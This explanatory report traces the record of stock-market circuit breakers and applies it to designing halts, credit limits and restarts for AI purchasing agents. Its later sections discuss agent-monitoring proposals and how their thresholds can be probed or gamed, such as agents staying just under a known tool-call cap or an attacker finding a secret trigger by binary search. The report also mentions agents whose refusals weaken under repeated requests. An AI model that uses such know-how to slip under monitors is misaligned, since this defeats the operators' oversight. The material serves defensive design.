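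Exceptions to a limit tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have passed. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. It had not reviewed the change when the faulty basket arrived two years later, and the looser setting let more of the sales through. Traders on another of its systems changed a maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, includes making sure that temporarily adjusted limits return to their old values. The distributor's software can do this automatically if every increase has an expiry date.

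## What have circuit breakers done in financial markets?

The checks that failed at Knight and Citigroup covered a single firm's orders. A circuit breaker pauses or slows trading for everyone when prices cross a set threshold. Stock exchanges have used such halts since 1988, so their record is the best available guide to what automatic halts can do. The results are mixed. US exchanges halted all trading four times in March 2020 and reopened without serious trouble, but China abandoned its circuit breaker after four trading days. Economists still disagree about whether a threshold speeds up the fall it is meant to interrupt.

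### The 1987 crash and the case for planned halts

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. President Reagan asked the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by the banker Nicholas Brady, to find out why. The task force (1988) concluded that a small number of institutions had made a sharp decline much worse. Some of them used "portfolio insurance", which meant selling automatically as prices fell. That day three of these sellers sold almost $2 billion of shares, and three sold stock index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) worth $2.8 billion. Other investors sold because they expected the automatic selling to continue.

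The task force recommended planned halts for three reasons. First, a halt gives brokers and clearinghouses time to settle up, collect margin calls from traders whose positions have lost value, and check that everyone is solvent. Second, it gives investors time to think and lets exchanges publicize how far sellers outnumber buyers, which may attract bargain hunters. Third, a rule that sometimes stops all selling can change how investors behave before a crash, because portfolio insurance assumes that an investor can always sell a huge amount quickly, and the rule makes that assumption harder to believe.

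Halts trap investors who want to sell, perhaps to raise cash for a margin call. They also interrupt the flow of prices, as Moser (1990) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago pointed out, and futures exchanges need share prices to work out who has gained and who has lost. The task force acknowledged such drawbacks but thought that halts of some kind were unavoidable. In October 1987 much of the trading had stopped anyway, in an unplanned way, because order systems were overloaded, phone lines were jammed and market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) were not responding.

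### How the US thresholds changed

The history of the US thresholds comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges, FINRA and several trading firms. Each threshold is a fall from the previous day's close.

| Adopted | Falls that stop trading | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19% | One hour; two hours |
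| 1996–97 | 350 and 550 points in the Dow, then about 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes; one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow | 30 minutes to two hours, or the rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; the rest of the day |

For nine years, the market never fell far enough to trigger the circuit breakers. In *Circuit Breakers*, Phillips (1997) questioned why people already considered them a success when nobody had experience restarting the market after a halt. She published this on October 14, 1997, and the first halt came on October 27.

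At 2:36 p.m. on October 27, the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow kept falling, and at 3:30 it reached the 550-point threshold. The rules closed the market for the day if the Dow reached that threshold in the last hour of trading, so trading ended early with the Dow down about 7%.

SEC staff later concluded that the thresholds were far too low. They were a fixed number of points and share prices had risen, so the first halt came after a fall of only 4.54%, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. There was also little sign that the market was running out of buyers. Exchanges had already switched to percentage thresholds, starting at 10%, by the time the staff published this analysis in September 1998.

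The current thresholds date from 2012. Each of the first two can stop trading only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m., while a 20% fall closes the market at any time of day. The S&P 500 replaced the Dow because it covers 500 companies instead of 30 and because the most heavily traded futures follow it.

### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

Exchanges lowered the thresholds in 2012 because a crash in 2010 had not triggered the old ones. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. on May 6 of that year, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official investigation. Investors cutting their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The Dow fell about 9% in those 13 minutes.

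At 2:45:28 the price of the futures dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The sale of only 1,100 contracts moved the price that far, Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on behalf of CME, the exchange where the futures trade. CME's software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The futures recovered first, and funds that track the S&P 500 followed. The original program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on it stopping.

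CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally. The timing fits, but CME was praising its own software, and buyers might have returned five seconds later anyway. A short pause suits this kind of crash well because the fall came from a temporary shortage of buyers. An advisory committee to the US market regulators agreed that the pause had worked, but warned that five seconds might not be enough if important news caused a fall (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

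The pause covered only the futures. Shares continued to trade, and about 14% of securities fell to at least 10% below their 2:40 prices. Over 300 fell by 60% or more, according to *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a study for the British government. Some traded for a penny against "stub quotes", placeholder bids that market makers had entered without expecting anyone to accept them.

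The market-wide breaker did not halt trading, because the Dow never fell 10%. Even if it had, the rules at the time did not allow a first-level halt after 2:30 p.m.

### Price bands for single shares

After the Flash Crash, the SEC banned stub quotes, and exchanges began halting trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far. They later replaced those halts with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how it works.

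Each share has a reference price, roughly its average over the last five minutes. For large companies, nobody may trade more than 5% above or below that price during most of the day. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can sell it below $95. If the lowest asking price drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for at least five minutes. Trading continues without a pause if a buyer takes the shares on offer within those 15 seconds.

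This kind of band would have prevented the penny trades of 2010, even without pausing trading. A share can still fall a long way over an hour if it falls gradually, because the reference price moves. The band is 10% for smaller companies. It was originally twice as wide just after the open, when prices jump around more, until exchanges ended that in February 2020.

### August 24, 2015: more than 1,200 halts in a day

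The bands had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when worry about the world economy sent share prices down before the US market opened. E-mini futures hit a 5% limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% lower and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

By the end of the day, exchanges had paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products (InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, the SEC's chair said (Markets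 Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

One explanation is that traders could not tell what the funds' baskets of shares were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. A trader who bought a cheap fund then might have been unable to sell the matching shares on the exchange that normally sets their price. But this can't fully explain the swings, because the price of a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, although all the shares it held had opened on time.

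Gerig and Murphy, economists at the SEC, looked for what the paused funds had in common. Out of 1,569 funds, 302 paused at least once. The quarter of funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that moved least closely with it. These are the funds that investors sell when they want to get out of US shares quickly. Funds also paused more often if their trading volume jumped or many of the standing orders to buy and sell them disappeared. A fund's size made no consistent difference.

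The market-wide breaker again did not trigger, this time because of a measurement problem. For any share that hadn't yet opened on its home exchange, the S&P 500 index still used Friday's closing price. The index therefore fell by at most 5.2%, while the shares in SPY's basket had lost about 8% at current prices. SEC staff described the discrepancy in a research note that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces in part. With current prices, the index would probably have fallen more than 7%, which would have halted the whole market. The company that calculates the index later switched to prices from all exchanges.

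### Four days in China

China introduced its first market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

On Monday, January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5%. Trading stopped and resumed, and within minutes the index was down 7%, which closed the market. The same thing happened faster on Thursday, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker starting Friday.

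Anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry, since a further fall of two points would prevent them from selling until the next day. Later that year, an advisory subcommittee told the SEC there was some evidence that selling intensified as prices neared the 7% threshold, and it recommended raising the first US threshold to 10%.

But investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The main Shanghai index also fell by more than 5% on two later days in January, with no circuit breaker in place. The circuit breaker probably made the first week worse, but it did not cause the sell-off.

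### The four US halts of March 2020

The circuit breakers tripped for the first time under the 2012 thresholds as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within two weeks, and each time all US exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
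| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16, 2020, trading halted one second after the market opened, before most companies in the index had traded on their home exchange. If the index had relied on stale prices, as it did in 2015, it might not have shown the fall.

Prices fell further after every halt, and on three of the four days the market closed below the level at which it had halted. But halts are meant to keep trading orderly, and shares may really have been worth 10% less that week, so how well trading worked afterwards is a better measure of their success. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that prices moved less from second to second once trading resumed, and that the opening and reopening auctions together drew about as many shares as an ordinary January opening. It concluded that the halts appeared to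 have calmed the market "without causing harm".

The exchanges were evaluating their own rules, but other research reached broadly similar conclusions. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts increased buying of the hardest-hit shares but also raised volatility and trading costs immediately after trading resumed. According to Investment Executive, the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts, while the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

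### Korea's record year

The US circuit breakers have not tripped since. In April 2025, when new tariffs sent shares down around the world, Japan's exchange briefly halted stock index futures, but the S&P 500's worst daily fall was about 6%.

Most of the newer evidence comes from South Korea. Its exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when an index falls 8%, and again at 15%, then reopens with a ten-minute auction. A 20% fall ends trading for the day (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026)). On November 6, 2026, the main index, KOSPI, had fallen 8% by 9:03 a.m. as investors sold technology shares, and the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)).

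Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar. If KOSPI futures move 5% in either direction and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading (orders that computers place for whole baskets of shares) in that direction for five minutes. Everyone else can carry on. By late September there had been 49 sidecars on KOSPI in 2026, compared with 26 in all of 2008, as reported by Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*

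Sidecars have not reliably stopped a fall. On both July 28 and 29, the exchange imposed one in early trading, but prices kept dropping and a full halt followed. Critics argue that orders pile up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards, and that investors rush to trade before a sidecar begins (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). The US had a similar rule from 1988 but dropped it in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with the setting of prices.

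By the end of July the exchange had imposed 72 sidecars across its two main markets but only eight full halts. These counts don't show whether sidecars work, because many sidecars follow rising prices, which can't trigger a circuit breaker for falling prices, and others may have come on days when the fall would have ended anyway. One Korean economist told Lee that the July falls were an inevitable correction after shares had become too expensive. If he is right, no five-minute restriction could have prevented them.

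### Why a threshold might attract prices

The Korean critics and the SEC's advisers both described the magnet effect, in which activity tends to speed up as it nears a halt threshold because people expect the halt. Finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam worked out the logic in a 1994 paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*.

A fund that has to sell 100,000 shares today would normally sell half now and half in an hour, because selling everything at once pushes the price down. But when the market is close to the threshold for a trading halt, the fund risks being unable to sell the second half if it waits. It may then accept a worse price and sell everything immediately. When many funds do this, prices fall faster and a halt becomes more likely, even though no fund has panicked or made a mistake.

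*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, which Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing published in 2024, reaches a similar result in a different way. Their model has two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. The optimists can tolerate this debt as long as they can sell when prices drop, but a halt prevents them from selling, and a large fall during the halt could wipe them out. They therefore have to reduce their debts before the halt begins. As the threshold approaches, they sell shares to the pessimists, who will only pay a low price.

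In this model a circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the threshold. Volatility rises more when pessimists own only a small share of the wealth, because the price has further to fall to reach what they are willing to pay. In the basic model the market stays closed for the rest of the day, so it is closer to China's 7% rule or the US 20% rule than to a 15-minute halt, which gives investors much less reason to rush.

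### Why the evidence doesn't settle it

A magnet effect is hard to detect because prices near a threshold often reach it anyway. Suppose an index moves up or down by half a percentage point at a time with equal probability, and traders ignore the circuit breaker. At −6%, the index has a 50% chance of falling to −7% before it recovers to −5%. At −6.5%, the chance is 75%. A magnet effect exists only if the breaker raises the chance above what it would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe the same day both with and without the breaker. Bad news makes the problem worse because it causes both the heavy selling and the approach to the threshold.

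The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the evidence from March 2020 did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Its main argument was that prices kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall before a halt, and where they settle later is little evidence of that speed.

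The near misses are better evidence. On March 11 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% before turning around, and on March 16 it came within one percentage point of the 13% threshold. A strong magnet effect would probably have pushed the index over the threshold on at least one of those days. But two cases are very few, and three of the four halts came so soon after the open that traders hardly had time to react. The index approached the threshold gradually only on March 18. The one group member who had also served on the SEC's advisory subcommittee no longer saw a need for a 10% threshold. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which has never been triggered, although the theory predicts the strongest effect there.

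Markets usually become calmer after an extreme moment, with or without a halt, so calm trading at 10 a.m. doesn't prove that a halt at 9:34 helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to account for this by measuring the change around each halt against the change in a comparison group. But a market-wide halt stops trading in every US share at once, so the comparison group has to come from other days or other markets, which differ in more ways than not having a halt.

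Halts of single securities offer many more cases. European rules let each trading venue set its own thresholds, and *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), by economists at the EU's markets regulator, uses the resulting halts. Such research can compare a halted share with similar shares that kept trading. The comparison is unreliable, though, because the halted share usually had the worst news, and investors who can't sell it may sell the similar ones instead. Studies of single shares also provide little evidence about market-wide halts, because investors in a halted share can still trade elsewhere.

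A magnet effect seems likely when the halt would be long and the next threshold is close, as in China. There is too little evidence to confirm or rule out the effect for the 15-minute halts in the US.

### How far apart should thresholds be?

In the two worst experiences with market-wide halts, the second threshold was close to the first and closed the market for the day. In October 1997 the second US threshold was less than three percentage points below the first, and the market reached it 24 minutes after reopening. In China the gap was two percentage points, and the market crossed it within minutes of reopening. SEC staff thought that the closeness of the second threshold, combined with the prospect of closing for the day, might have added to the selling in 1997.

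In March 2020, the first and second thresholds were six percentage points apart, and the second never tripped. This evidence covers only four days, and the market came close to the second threshold on one of them, but it also supports leaving a wide gap between a short pause and a long closure. The record doesn't show how wide the gap should be, or whether the first threshold should be 7% or 10%. US exchanges have raised and lowered the first threshold over three decades, usually in response to the most recent problem.

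A threshold set as a fixed amount also needs occasional adjustment if the quantity it measures keeps growing. In 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow was a 12% drop. By October 1997, even a 350-point fall was less than 5%.

### Stopping linked markets together

The Brady task force considered coordination the chief lesson of 1987. Shares, futures and options on the same companies are one market, because traders buy in one place and sell in another. On October 19, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system became useless for such trades, so traders could no longer buy cheap futures and sell shares against them. With fewer buyers, futures dropped further below the price of shares, which frightened shareholders into selling.

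In March 2020 the exchanges coordinated much better, though some trades still took place after the halts began. A central system checks the S&P 500 every second and sends a message to all stock exchanges when it crosses a threshold. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly. But CME did not receive that message automatically. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded during these delays over the four days with halts. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun.

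The overnight limit on futures also differed from the daytime limit on shares. Futures could fall only 5% overnight, and they were stuck at that limit before the market opened on March 9, 12 and 16, 2020. Investors could see that shares would open sharply lower, but not whether they would fall the 7% that would halt trading. CME widened its overnight limit to 7% that October. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, argues that the rules before the open still need to work more like those during the day.

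Almost nobody disputes that linked markets should stop together, but it is less clear that they should restart together. After a halt, CME now reopens its futures five minutes before share trading resumes, so that stock traders have a recent price to go by.

### How markets reopen

After a halt, a share's home exchange restarts trading with an auction. It collects orders during the halt, then matches as many buyers and sellers as possible at one price. Other exchanges generally wait until the home exchange has reopened the share. In March 2020 every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

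An auction can still produce a bad price if too few people take part. Some exchanges use collars, which limit how far the auction price may be from a reference price. If the price would fall outside the collar, the exchange extends the auction to give buyers more time to respond. In March 2020, exchange-traded products that reopened with collars were less likely to need another pause soon afterwards. Collars may not explain this result, since the products on each exchange may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq was persuaded to adopt them.

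Practice also seems to help. The fourth reopening was the fastest, and traders in the working group said that uncertainty about the procedures had faded after the first halt. But the fourth halt was also the easiest, because it came at midday, when every share already had a recent price. The exchanges run industry-wide tests four times a year. The group recommended requiring important trading firms to take part in at least one test a year, including a check that they can send orders after a halt.

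How long a halt should last is still an open question. Five seconds may have been enough in 2010, when buyers had only briefly disappeared, but US exchanges once thought two hours were necessary. They shortened the halts in 1996 because computers had made it quicker to handle a flood of orders. In 2021 the working group kept the halt at 15 minutes, partly because CME had just changed when futures reopen and the group didn't want to change both at once. Some markets restrict prices instead of halting trading. In Hong Kong, when the price of a major share moves too far within five minutes, trading continues for another five minutes inside a fixed price band.

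## When should dealings with agents halt, and how should they restart?

A credit limit doesn't block any orders until it is reached. Suppose agents owe the distributor $1 million in total, half of its combined limit, when a shared fault makes dozens of them order goods that their principals don't want. They can add another $1 million before they reach the limit. A circuit breaker that stopped them after the first $200,000 would prevent the other $800,000 of exposure.

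Stock exchanges are an imperfect model for the distributor because they watch a price that everyone can see, and when US exchanges halt, they all halt together. The distributor ships ovens, extends credit and lets agents read its records, and no single number measures whether all of that is going well. If it stops selling, its customers can buy elsewhere. An exchange also hopes that buyers will come back during the pause, while the distributor needs time to find out what went wrong. The calm trading after the US halts of March 2020 is therefore weak evidence about whether a halt would help a seller. The analogy works better for a marketplace where many agents trade one thing, such as computing time, at a common price.

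### Proposals for stopping agents

The broadest proposal is Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). It describes markets where AI agents trade with one another in a controlled environment, connected to the outside world only through monitored channels. Software would watch for signs of a cascade, such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. It would respond mildly at first, perhaps by charging a very active agent more per transaction or limiting how often it can send requests. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues give no numbers for these triggers. Their market is only a proposal, and they suggest starting with prototypes for narrow uses.

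*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives numerical thresholds for halting an agent. Its software compares what an agent is doing with its normal behavior, using scoring models from two different companies, and freezes the agent if the difference exceeds two standard deviations and both scorers agree. By default, it also treats more than 40 tool calls or 120 messages as abnormal. The system's blockchain records can lag by up to about six seconds, so a local copy of the control stops the agent immediately. A panel of people then decides whether to unfreeze it. Ruan and Zhang had run only a feasibility pilot with five agents, and their main experiments were still in progress.

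*AgentCity* freezes an agent in one step, whereas *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes three steps. The proposal concerns agents that refuse a bad request at first but give in after repeated attempts. When an agent's refusals weaken by more than one standard deviation from normal, the software logs a warning and monitors the agent more closely. If they weaken further, the software removes some of the agent's tools and requires human approval for high-impact actions. The last step is to freeze the agent and send the case for review. The paper leaves the thresholds for the second and third steps to future work.

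Reid and colleagues also recommend tiered circuit breakers and transaction delays. Who can operate a breaker depends on who governs the agents, and on the open web nobody can stop every agent.

The Bank of England is still considering whether financial markets need something similar. In June 2026 Breeden asked whether they need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A kill switch stops one participant or system completely. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

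The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, took a more gradual approach in November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions, but it wanted safeguards to grow as agents gained authority. In a survey published in October, 46% of responding financial firms had deployed agents that can act within set restrictions, and only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

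| Proposal | What triggers it | What it does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Signs of a cascade, without numbers | Raises costs, limits requests or pauses the market | None; a design |
| Ruan and Zhang | Behavior two standard deviations from normal, or too many tool calls or messages | Freezes one agent until people release it | A five-agent pilot |
| *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* | Weakening refusals | Logs, then restricts, then freezes | None; two thresholds still open |
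| Reid and colleagues | Set by whoever governs the agents | Delays transactions or halts in tiers | None from live use |
| Bank of England | Faulty AI models disrupting a market | Might limit or stop trading | Simulations under way |

None of these proposals comes with results from real dealings between organizations. A seller that wants a breaker now has to design its own.

### Designing a halt for one seller

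Unpaid invoices are the most reliable sign of trouble, but on 30-day credit they take a month to show up, so the distributor needs earlier signals too. If a buyer suddenly orders ten times as often as usual, the distributor can see it within minutes. Disputes and returns take a few days to appear, and they may be the first sign that an agent is buying things its principal doesn't want.

The most useful signal is probably many buyers doing the same odd thing at once. Suppose each of the 200 agents has a 1% chance on any day of placing an order more than five times its usual size. On an average day, two of them will. If the agents act independently, ten or more will do so on the same day only about once in 70 years, so ten such orders in a day are good evidence of a common cause. If they trigger a halt, somebody still has to find out whether that cause is a fault, because honest buyers can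 also have reasons to act together. A heat wave can break refrigerators in dozens of restaurants on one afternoon, and a price cut can attract large orders from many buyers.

The evidence should also determine whom to stop. If one buyer behaves oddly, the distributor should stop that buyer and any accounts it can link to the same principal, who could otherwise continue under another name. If the odd orders all come from agents that use the same software, the distributor can stop that group. If they come from buyers with no visible link, the buyers may share a model that the distributor can't identify, so it should stop extending credit to any agent.

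The distributor can stop giving credit and still sell a refrigerator the same day to a buyer that pays first. Prepayment isn't enough if an attacker may have hijacked the agent, because the real customer could dispute the card charge. In that case the distributor should hold the order until a person at the buyer confirms it. It should cut off access to records completely, because merely restricting access would only slow a leak.

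| Signal | Trigger (invented figures) | Whom it covers | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order rate | Ten times the buyer's usual hourly rate | The buyer and linked accounts | Prepayment only |
| Record requests | More than 100 in a day | The agent | Access off |
| Disputes | Three in a week among buyers using the same agent software | That group | Prepayment, and unshipped orders held |
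| Similar behavior | Ten buyers in a day place orders five times their usual size | All agents | No new credit, and the unusual orders held |
| Growth in debt | Agents' total debt rises by $200,000 in a day | All agents | No new credit |

Orders already in progress need rules of their own:

- The software should refuse a new credit order with a clear reason and a time to try again, or the agent may keep resending it.
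- If the distributor has accepted an order but not shipped it, it should hold the goods and keep the credit reserved. Its terms of sale need to allow this.
- It should ask the factory to pause work on custom ovens, but cancel them only after speaking to the buyer, because cancellation might cost as much as a default.
- Payments, returns and cancellations should always go through.

A badly designed halt could easily break the last rule. If the distributor locks a buyer's agent out of the order portal, the agent may also be unable to pay its invoices. Some experts on a consortium run by the Bank of England and another UK regulator worried that a kill switch that shut off one system could also impede payments across the financial system, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

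### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose the distributor sorts its 200 agents into 50 connected groups, and each group's breaker has a 1% chance per day of tripping for no reason. That makes 50 × 365 × 0.01, or about 180 needless halts a year. On about 40% of days, the distributor would stop at least one group by mistake. If real trouble occurs twice a year and the breaker always catches it, only about one alarm in 90 is genuine.

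Whether this is acceptable depends on what a needless halt costs. At a 10% margin, a group of four buyers that each order $5,000 of goods a week brings in about $400 of profit per working day. If a one-day switch to prepayment loses half of those orders, it costs the distributor $200, and 180 such halts a year cost $36,000. The breaker would pay for itself if it prevented two $20,000 defaults a year. A full stop would cost twice as much in lost orders and probably drive some customers away for good. The distributor can therefore use a sensitive trigger for a mild response, but it needs a much stricter one for anything that stops all 200 agents.

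More triggers bring more false alarms. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud by agents that spend money, combined seven detectors with a false-alarm rate of 10% each. Together they sent 47% of cases for review; fully independent detectors would have sent 52%. The benchmark fixes this by setting the false-alarm rate for the combined decision instead of for each detector. If the distributor tolerates one needless halt a month across all 50 groups, each group's breaker, with all its triggers together, may go off by mistake on only about one day in 1,500. A stricter setting will miss more real faults, or catch them later.

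*AgentCity*'s threshold looks too sensitive by this standard. Ruan and Zhang assume a false-alarm rate of 2.28%, the share of a bell curve that lies more than two standard deviations above the average. At that rate, eight independent checks per task would freeze 17% of honest tasks. Agents' behavior also may not follow a bell curve. Requiring two scorers to agree may help less than it seems to, because an honest agent that does something unusual will probably look unusual to both. An attacker has to fool only one of them to avoid the freeze.

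The distributor can estimate its own rate with a trial run. The guard in *Agentic Commerce Bench* has a mode that scores actions without blocking them. If the distributor ran its breaker that way for three months, it could count the halts that would have occurred and adjust the thresholds before connecting the breaker to its order system.

### Tripping a halt on purpose

A rival supplier could trip the breaker on purpose to take customers from the distributor. In the design above, ten outsized orders in a day stop credit for all agents. The rival could register ten companies for $200 each, build up a short history of small orders for each, and have each place one outsized order on the busiest day of the year, then cancel it before anything shipped. For about $2,000 plus the cost of the small orders, it would cut off credit to 200 customers, some of whom would then buy from the rival.

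The best defense is to limit which customers a signal can affect. If ten unverified newcomers behave alike, the breaker should stop credit only for unverified newcomers. It should stop credit for established customers only when several of them behave oddly. To cause a general halt, a rival would then have to buy and pay for months under several verified names, or hijack real customers' agents. This rule would miss the start of a real fault that appears first among newcomers, but the distributor's separate $100,000 limit on unverified buyers already caps that loss.

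Somebody might also try to trigger a halt against one particular customer. A restaurant's competitor could send a burst of orders in the restaurant's name to make the restaurant lose its credit. The distributor should count an order toward a buyer's trigger only if it came with that buyer's credentials. It should log orders placed in the buyer's name without those credentials as attempted impersonation and warn the buyer.

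Repeated false halts can do damage even if each one is brief, because after the fifth in a month, staff may turn the breaker off, perhaps just before an attacker places harmful orders. Temporarily raising a threshold is safer than turning the breaker off, and the change should expire automatically.

### Should the triggers be secret?

Tomašev and colleagues want a market to withhold details of its monitoring and oversight from all participating agents, so that agents can't exploit them. An agent that knows the distributor reacts when orders reach ten times the usual rate can order at nine times that rate, and one that knows *AgentCity*'s cap of 40 tool calls can stop at 39.

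Ruan and Zhang favor openness. In their system, the rules are programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read, so people can verify what governs the agents without interpreting the agents' reasoning. Exchanges also publish their thresholds, so traders can plan around them. An honest restaurant chain would benefit in the same way. If it knows that it will lose its credit after a burst of orders, it can spread the orders for three new branches over a week or call ahead.

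An attacker can also discover a secret threshold quickly when agents are cheap. Suppose the breaker stops any new buyer that places more than a secret number of orders per hour, somewhere between 1 and 100. An attacker can find the number with about seven accounts, halving the range with each one, for perhaps $1,400 in registration fees. The distributor can make this discovery less useful by varying the threshold at random, say between eight and twelve orders an hour, because the attacker then has to stay below eight to be safe.

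A published trigger might set off a magnet effect, a rush to buy before the halt, but only if buyers can see the halt coming and would lose by waiting. Everyone can watch a share index approach a 7% fall. If the distributor announces that it stops credit when agents' total debt rises by $200,000 in a day, buyers still can't see how much the debt has risen, so they don't know when to rush. Most could also buy elsewhere during a halt. They would have more reason to hurry if ovens were scarce or if all suppliers used the same rule. Experience in markets suggests that a rush is most likely when a halt is long and a second threshold is close to the first. A seller that publishes its triggers should start with a short, mild measure, such as a few hours of prepayment, and leave a wide gap before any full stop.

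If the trigger is secret, buyers can't rush to order before a known threshold is reached. But the market evidence comes from published thresholds, so it can't show whether buyers who only suspect a halt would order as usual or order early to be safe.

The distributor should publish its credit limits, what happens during a halt and how a buyer can get its credit back. It should also publish the rules for halting all agents, because customers need to plan for halts they did nothing to cause. It should keep the running totals private. It had also better keep the exact fraud thresholds for a single buyer secret and vary them, bearing in mind that a determined attacker can estimate them.

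### How to restart

US exchanges reopen on a timer after most halts, whether or not anybody knows why prices fell. Waiting 15 minutes doesn't repair faulty software or remove an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues would allow full activity to resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. They also call for a safe way to resume when the interruption turns out to have been unwarranted. For the distributor, a restart might go like this:

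1. Staff save the orders, messages and credentials that led to the halt.
2. They phone a person at the buyer, on a number they already had, and ask whether the firm meant to place the orders. A hijacked agent would simply confirm its own orders.
3. They look for the cause. The buyer may have changed its agent's instructions, or a vendor may have updated the model. Members of the Bank's consortium noted that vendors often make such changes at short notice and that firms have limited control over them.
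4. If the alarm was false, staff restore the buyer's full credit at once. If there was a real fault, the buyer stays on prepayment until it has been fixed.
5. After a real fault, credit returns in stages. A buyer with a $20,000 limit might get $5,000 for the first 30 days, $10,000 for the next 30 and then the full amount, provided that it pays every invoice on time.
6. Staff release held orders a few at a time and ask each buyer to reconfirm, because it may have bought the same oven elsewhere during the halt.

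If staff got the diagnosis wrong, the lower limits reduce the distributor's loss from $20,000 to $5,000. A few weeks of good orders are only weak evidence that the agent is safe. An honest firm whose agent was hijacked may find two months of reduced credit harsh, so the distributor could restore full credit sooner if the firm pays a deposit.

A test environment can also help with the diagnosis. *Agentic Commerce Bench* includes an offline copy of a shop, with a wallet, a catalog, and both honest and hostile trading partners. The distributor could offer a similar environment to a buyer whose agent ordered crates instead of single pans. Passing the test would suggest that this error was gone, but the distributor still wouldn't know whether the buyer intends to pay.

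If the distributor has to stop one of its own agents, it must also find any work that the agent delegated. A purchasing agent may have asked three other agents to negotiate with suppliers, and those agents might continue after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track every delegated task. The distributor can do this for its own agents, but it can't see which agents a buyer's agent has delegated work to.

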